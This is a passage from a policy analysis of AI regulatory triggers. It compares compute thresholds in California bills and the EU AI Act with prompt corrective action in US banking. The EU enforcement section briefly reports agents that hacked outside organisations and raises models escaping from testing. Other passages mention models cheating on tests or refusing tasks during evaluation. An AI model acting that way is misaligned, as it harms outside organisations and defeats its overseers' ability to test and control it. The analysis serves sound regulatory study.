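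L counts only the loss that the pause itself averts, as a multiple of the pause's cost. A catastrophe could therefore do far more than ten times the damage of a pause without justifying one. Suppose a month's pause costs $100 million and the feared disaster would do $1 billion in damage. L is 10 if the developer can fix the problem within the month. If there is only an even chance that it can, and the disaster otherwise happens later, L is 5 and the pause is no longer worth its cost.

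A reporting duty is much easier to justify than an order to take a model offline. Suppose a report costs 0.01 units and lets officials avert a tenth of a 5-unit loss, or 0.5 units. For a triggered model, the average saving is 14 percent of 0.5, or 0.07 units, which is seven times the cost. Requiring the same report for every model would cost more than it saved, since the average saving would be only 1 percent of 0.5, or 0.005 units. A weak trigger such as training compute can therefore be good enough to decide who files a report, even though it is far too weak to decide whose model goes offline.

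Drafters who want a trigger to justify a burdensome duty would do best to reduce false alarms. If the trigger in the example flagged every dangerous model, the chance that a flagged model was dangerous would rise only from 14 to 17 percent. If it instead flagged 1 percent of harmless models rather than 5, that chance would rise to 45 percent. But a stricter test usually misses more dangerous models.

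### Prompt corrective action in American banking

Since 1991, American bank law has imposed costly duties when a fixed trigger is met. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors had often delayed action against failing banks while losses grew. Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly strong steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

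The table gives two of the ratios for national banks, taken from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the government's online text of the regulation. Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan for more than a safe one. The leverage ratio compares core capital with all assets. Most of the duties come from the statute, in govinfo's *Banks and Banking*.

| Level | Capital / risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
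|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No extra duties |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs a waiver to accept deposits gathered by brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss its managers |
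| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Regulators can use these powers without proving that a bank will fail. The law treats a bank as knowing its capital level from the day its quarterly report is due, so the evidence usually comes from the bank's own accounts. If something happens between reports that could move the bank to a lower level, the bank has 15 days to notify the regulator.

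Regulators can also act on judgment, but doing so takes longer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, can treat a bank as one category lower if its condition is unsafe or it has not corrected a poor rating in an area such as management. The office must first give the bank notice and a chance for a hearing. It cannot use this power to put a bank in the critical category, so only the capital figure can trigger the 90-day deadline.

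The system's first severe test was the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest levels between 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without first reaching those levels. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the system's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The typical loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the failed banks that had not reached those levels. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the system reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

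The trigger predicted bank failure quite well. It caught 270 of 295 failed banks, or 92 percent, and 47 percent of the banks it caught had failed by the end of the period. Regulators were rating about 8,600 banks in early 2006, so the trigger caught only about 4 percent of the banks that survived. Those error rates are close to the ones in the AI example. The bank trigger gave much stronger evidence than the one in the AI example, mainly because about 3 percent of banks failed, while the example assumes that 1 percent of models are dangerous.

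The capital trigger came late. A bank with $100 million in assets and $5 million in capital has a leverage ratio of 5 percent. If borrowers stop repaying $2 million of its loans, the ratio stays at 5 percent until the bank records the loss, then drops to about 3.1 percent. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in 2007, before the wave of failures. Its later review found that in early 2007, the banks that would go on to fail already had twice the share of bad loans that healthy banks had. Nearly half of the failed banks had been below the capital line for two quarters or fewer when they failed.

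Regulators had often seen the trouble well before then. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, regulators took no enforcement action against half until the last 180 days before failure. The crisis is therefore an awkward precedent for supporters of either fixed triggers or discretion, because the fixed trigger forced officials to act too late and officials who were free to act earlier often did not.

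*Fixing prompt corrective action*, a journal article, reports that average loss rates at failed banks were higher than before the system existed. The severity of the crisis may explain much of that, and regulators told GAO that the system was not designed for such a sudden decline. They also described benefits that loss rates don't measure, saying that the system led banks to hold extra capital to stay clear of the trigger and made it easier for state officials to close a failing bank when others were pressing them to wait.

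GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers based on things other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. It warned that a more sensitive trigger would also force action against a larger number of healthy banks. Regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013 but had added no other kind of trigger by June 2015, according to GAO's follow-up.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

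Capital measures the danger that bank regulators care about much more directly than compute measures the risk of a catastrophe. A bank that runs out of capital cannot cover its debts, almost by definition, while a model trained with more than 10^26 operations can be harmless. Regulators could also check the bank trigger against thousands of banks and hundreds of failures. Nobody can calculate the error rates of an AI trigger in the same way, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and there has been no catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines.

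A bank rated undercapitalised can recover by raising money, but a developer cannot reduce the compute it has already used. A suspension based on compute alone would therefore never end. An AI trigger with serious consequences would need a condition that developers can correct, such as a missing safeguard or a failed security test.

Closing a bank is also easier to manage than shutting down an AI service. The 90-day deadline gives potential buyers time to examine the bank's loans, and officials told GAO that this brings higher bids. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers had no such notice and no buyer took over the service. But a late response to a failing bank mostly costs money, which the insurance fund can pay, while closing an AI developer will not retrieve model weights that someone has already copied.

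The bank system is also designed for trouble that comes in stages. In the crisis, 108 of the 270 banks that went through the process and failed had skipped the first level, because their capital fell so fast that they entered at one of the two lower levels. A single training run might likewise take an AI model past several thresholds at once. Legislators who write a graduated system for AI should let officials go straight to the strongest step the facts support.

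### Disputes about the metric

When a number decides whether officials must act, a company in trouble has a strong incentive to influence that number. IndyMac, a large Californian savings bank, received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008 but counted the money in its March figures, according to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*. This kept the bank in the "well capitalised" category, so it could keep accepting brokered deposits without a waiver. It failed in July, costing the insurance fund $10.7 billion.

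*OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), a report by the Treasury's inspector general, found that a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision had authorised IndyMac's backdating. The report covers six savings banks that backdated capital. In one case, a senior official at the agency told his staff to have the bank do it. In another, the agency objected, the bank went ahead anyway, and the agency let the figures stand. Congress had written the trigger to stop supervisors from being lenient with weak banks, but some supervisors got around it by approving or accepting backdated capital figures.

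An AI developer would likewise hold most of the records showing whether it had crossed a legal threshold. SB 1047 would have provided a partial check by requiring companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model. The companies would have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. The state could then have compared those records with the developer's own count of the computing it used. The check would have been much weaker for a developer that trained on its own chips, because no outside supplier would have had records of the training.

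Arguing about the metric usually still takes less work than arguing about the future. Anyone with the bank statements could establish that IndyMac's money arrived on 9 May. Investigators could settle many questions about training compute in a similar way, using chip logs and invoices. Test scores offer less of this advantage, since experts might spend a week explaining to a judge how they scored a model's cheating when they could have used that week to address whether the model was dangerous.

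### Models that stay below the line

A fixed trigger also provides evidence about models that stay below it. In the example of 2,000 models, 1,885 do not set off the trigger, and 4 of those are dangerous. That is about 0.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for models in general. A developer could fairly tell a court that staying below the trigger was evidence of safety.

That evidence becomes much weaker if developers learn to keep most of their dangerous models below the line. Suppose the trigger then catches 20 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent. Of the 1,897 untriggered models, 16 would be dangerous, or about 0.8 percent, so staying below the line would be almost no evidence that a model is safe. A court that had heard only about the trigger's original accuracy would give that evidence too much weight.

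If officials tried to act against a model that had not met a trigger, the developer could also object that the legislature had decided where danger begins and that an official should not change that decision. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, for instance, OpenAI could point out that a state official had found the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could reply that a reporting threshold was never meant to define safe conduct, but making that argument would take time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might use compute as evidence of whether a harm was foreseeable, even where no statute sets a threshold. A developer with a small model could use the same reasoning in its defence.

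The 25 banks that failed without becoming undercapitalised never tripped the trigger. They cost the insurance fund an average of $443 million each, compared with $246 million for banks that had gone through the process, though they were also generally larger. GAO thinks they may have had more capital but fewer assets they could sell quickly, or less stable funding. These failures are evidence that a trigger can miss cases, but only a hint that it might make officials complacent. GAO does not report that supervisors took the banks' capital ratios as proof of health.

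Bank regulations in the eCFR guard in two ways against treating good capital ratios as proof that a bank is safe. They preserve the regulator's other powers, so a bank cannot use its ratios to block an order against unsafe practices. They also generally forbid banks to mention their capital category in advertisements. SB 1047 had a version of the first protection, since its duties applied in addition to other laws and did not limit existing remedies. An AI statute could add the second by barring developers from advertising that a model is below a legal threshold, though a court would have to consider whether that restricted truthful speech too much. Even with both protections, an official who believed that a model below the threshold was dangerous would still have to prove it, probably with less information than the law would have required about a model above it.

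## Laws that combine fixed triggers with judgment

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can subject a dangerous model below the compute threshold to the same duties as models above it. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to prove that the model should be exempt. Both decisions require judgment, and the threshold determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case.

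The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Their developers must address dangers such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard becomes harder to meet whenever somebody releases a better model. To make the standard easier to apply, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The American state laws use a threshold ten times higher.

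### Who has to prove what

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. With the 30,000 chips in the earlier example, a model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations in less than ten days. If the two weeks started only when the model passed the threshold, a developer could finish a run of 2×10^25 operations before its notice was due.

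Under the Commission's guidelines, notification may be due before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify when they commit resources to the main training run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold.

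As Pistillo and colleagues explain, the Act counts the computing used to produce synthetic data, such as text that one model writes to train another. SB 53 leaves open whether that computing counts. Counting it may do little to stop distillation. Suppose a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token writes a trillion tokens to teach a smaller one. At two operations per parameter, the writing takes 4×10^23 operations. If the smaller model uses 5×10^24 operations in its own training, its total is 5.4×10^24, still well below the threshold. It would cross the threshold only if the Commission also counted the computing used to train the larger model.

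A developer that notifies the Commission may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The developer must substantiate this claim, or the model stays in the category. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so pointing only to safeguards would probably fail.

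This argument should become easier to make as the threshold ages. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations would have been among the most capable in the world in 2023, but its developer could now show that it is far behind GPT-6 Astra. However, the word "exceptionally" suggests that few models should leave the category this way. If dozens of ordinary models could, the Commission might prefer to raise the threshold.

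| Step | Who carries the burden | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | The model meets the condition or will meet it |
| Presumption | Nobody, once the compute is established | Nothing about the model's actual danger |
| Rebuttal | Developer | The model presents no systemic risks |
| Designation below the threshold | Commission | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model |
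| Reassessment of a designated model | Developer, after at least six months | Objective, detailed and new reasons |
| Change to the threshold | Commission | The change is necessary to reflect the state of the art |

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters and the size of the training data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists other Annex criteria, such as benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and its number of users.

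One of the criteria contains its own fixed trigger. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A fairly weak model might therefore qualify because it is popular. One reason for this, according to *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, is that a model's biases can become a systemic risk when enough people use it.

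Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission probably cannot designate the small virus model that the American laws miss, however dangerous it is. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the virus model works only with viral genomes.

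The European Commission's *Article 51* instructs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary and to add benchmarks as technology changes. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block an amendment but do not have to pass a new law, whereas California's legislature would. The Commission can change the threshold and supplement it with other tests, but it probably could not drop compute altogether. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* raises the same problem for American agencies, since a power to update a compute threshold might not let an agency switch to a different measure. If Congress copied the European design, it would have to grant that power expressly because of the limits on delegation.

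### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines. The EU amended the Act in July and delayed many of its other rules, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

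On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some unnamed developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

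Under the procedure in a 2026 EU regulation, the European Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine. Anthropic had much less protection against the Commerce Department's suspension order in June, though a fine is rarely as urgent as a suspension.

In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. This question probably arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer might therefore have to notify the Commission of a model still in training, but then argue that the Act does not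 apply if it escapes from a test.

It is unclear whether any developer has rebutted the presumption, whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, or whether it has published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text at the end of July, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

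### Compute first, then tests

A two-stage law uses compute to choose which models to test, then uses the test results to decide which models to restrict. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed this in reply to Newsom, who had asked when he vetoed SB 1047 whether regulation should depend on compute or on a system's actual risks.

Suppose a two-stage law covers general-purpose models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and a company plans one called Heron that will take 4×10^25. The company notifies the regulator before training, and at that stage commits only to having the finished model tested. Outside testers then switch off Heron's safeguards and measure its abilities in biology and hacking. Heron gives a novice little information about pathogens beyond what a search engine would provide. But it breaks into 9 of 12 practice networks, and the law requires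 safeguards for any model that breaks into more than 6. The company has to block hacking requests from ordinary customers and may offer the full abilities only to approved security firms. It has no extra duties for biology. If Heron had broken into only 2 networks, the company could have released it without restrictions.

The regulator would still have had to decide beforehand how many attempts Heron got at each network and how to score cheating. The advantage is that it has to settle those questions only for models that somebody tests.

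Another company trains a hypothetical model, Wren, with 6×10^24 operations, partly on a larger model's answers. That is below the threshold, so nobody notifies the regulator or tests Wren. Six weeks after its release, researchers give Wren better tools and more time to reason, and it breaks into 8 of the 12 networks. The law would have required safeguards if anyone had run the test earlier.

A law with only these two stages would give the regulator no power over Wren. Under the EU Act, the scientific panel could alert the Commission, which could consider Wren's benchmark results, autonomy and tools. But the Commission would have to find that Wren's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of a high-impact model, which might be hard if Wren were very good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. If the company had published Wren's weights, thousands of people might have copied them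 before the Commission reached a decision.

Transformer expects dangerous abilities to appear first in the models that use the most compute. On that view, the regulator could treat Heron's results as a warning about models like Wren. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Heron used nearly seven times as much compute as Wren, so at that rate the regulator would have about two years' warning. Distillation could make the warning much shorter, because a competitor can start training a model on Heron's answers as soon as Heron is on sale.

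Testing every model instead would be expensive. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 60 of them above the threshold, and a full set of tests costs $2 million per model. Testing the 60 costs $120 million. Testing the other 940 costs $1.88 billion, and if two of them are dangerous, that is $940 million for each dangerous model found. Small developers would also struggle to pay for the tests, which is Transformer's main objection to abandoning compute thresholds.

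A law could instead require a short automated test for every model and the full set of tests only for those with worrying scores. At $20,000 per model, the short test would cost less than $19 million for all 940. It would miss some dangerous models, particularly ones that need special tools to perform well, but it might have found Wren.

Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using benchmark scores to identify high-impact models. The method would combine several general tests, such as MMLU-Pro for academic questions and HumanEval for programming, into one weighted score. The regulator would choose a reference model to set the threshold, and experts would update the method every six months. This could identify a cheap model with broad abilities, but it would probably miss Wren if Wren were good only at hacking. Leading models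 were also already scoring near the maximum on HumanEval by 2025.

### Covering models that regulators do not yet understand

Compute thresholds attract legislators partly because the largest models may have abilities that nobody has seen before. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a more direct approach, an "epistemic" definition based on what regulators know. The approach is modeled on the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States. Any other substance is legally "new", and a company needs the agency's clearance before making it.

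An AI law could likewise put extra duties on unfamiliar models and remove them once officials understood a model's abilities and risks. Nobody would have to revise a compute threshold to exempt old models. Developers would also have a reason to share evidence, because helping officials understand a model could end the extra duties sooner. A law that penalises bad test results gives developers a reason to withhold evidence.

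It is hard to decide when a model is new. A chemist can identify a substance by its molecular structure, but a developer may change a model every week, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. If every changed version counted as new, officials would have thousands to examine. The paper concludes that legislators would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a regulator with a set process for classifying models. If the proxy were compute, the law would again fail to cover Wren.

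Regulators can also understand a model well and know it is dangerous. The original chemicals list included asbestos because companies were already using it. An epistemic definition would therefore need a separate law for known dangers. Without one, a model could leave the category just as officials became sure it could help someone build a weapon.

### Choosing what to measure in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's first expert group published in June 2025, groups possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of making a model, the model's abilities, or its effects once people use it. It recommends considering how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the result, and whether outsiders can verify it. The measures in the debate do quite differently on these criteria:

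| Measure | Known before training? | Easy to measure? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | Fairly | Often, from chip and cloud records |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, if the law uses the previous year | Yes | Yes, from accounts |
| Benchmark score | No | Not very, because it depends on the set-up | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of commercial users | No | Fairly | With the developer's records |

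Compute and revenue do best on these criteria, which helps explain why SB 53 uses them. But the criteria cover only convenience, so a legislature that relied on them alone could choose measures that track danger poorly. It could instead use different measures for different duties. Compute is good enough for deciding who must notify the state before training, test results are better for deciding who needs safeguards against hacking, and the number of users suits duties about widespread bias.

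In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that early implementation decisions will shape California's approach for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53's thresholds would not detect such automation, because a company's revenue and the compute behind a model do not measure how much of the company's research its models are doing.

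### Principles first, and what happens when officials do nothing

The Centre for the Governance of AI's advice to start with principles and add rules later fits some parts of these laws better than others. *From Principles to Rules* treats principles and rules as ends of a spectrum, and accepts that the right level of detail may vary between requirements. A regulator could start by telling developers to test for dangerous abilities. After seeing several companies' results, it might learn that the tests understated models' abilities because the models had refused some tasks, and then add a rule on how to score refusals.

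The EU has done roughly this for developers' conduct. The Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice supplies more detail. Developers that sign the code give the European Commission their safety frameworks and model reports, while those that have not signed must explain how they intend to comply with the Act. To determine which developers are covered, the EU began with a fixed threshold and left judgment for later. That order makes sense because a developer cannot follow a principle until it knows that the law applies to it.

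The main objection to a combined law is that it may have the problems of both its parts. Somebody has to keep the threshold up to date, which the EU has already had trouble doing, and the regulator needs experts who can judge rebuttals, designations and test results. Governments have to compete with AI companies for those experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

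Supporters can reply that each part corrects some of the other's mistakes. If the EU threshold covers a harmless model, the developer can contest the presumption, and if it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can designate it. The law also still partly works when officials are slow. A developer whose model is above the threshold has duties even if the Commission has not changed the number or lacks the staff to consider a rebuttal. If the law depended entirely on official decisions, that developer would have no duties until the regulator acted.

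That reply is convincing for models above the threshold, but Wren's developer has no duties until the Commission acts. A legislature could shift some of the burden to developers by requiring them to notify the regulator whenever a smaller model matched a listed reference model on certain tests. Developers might then run fewer tests, so the law would have to require a minimum set.

Better procedures would also help developers above the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal, so the developer of a harmless model could spend months complying while waiting for one. A legislature could require an answer within 60 days. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the threshold, but a review has no effect if officials ignore it. The threshold could instead change automatically each year unless officials intervened, though legislators would first have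 to agree whether it should go up or down.
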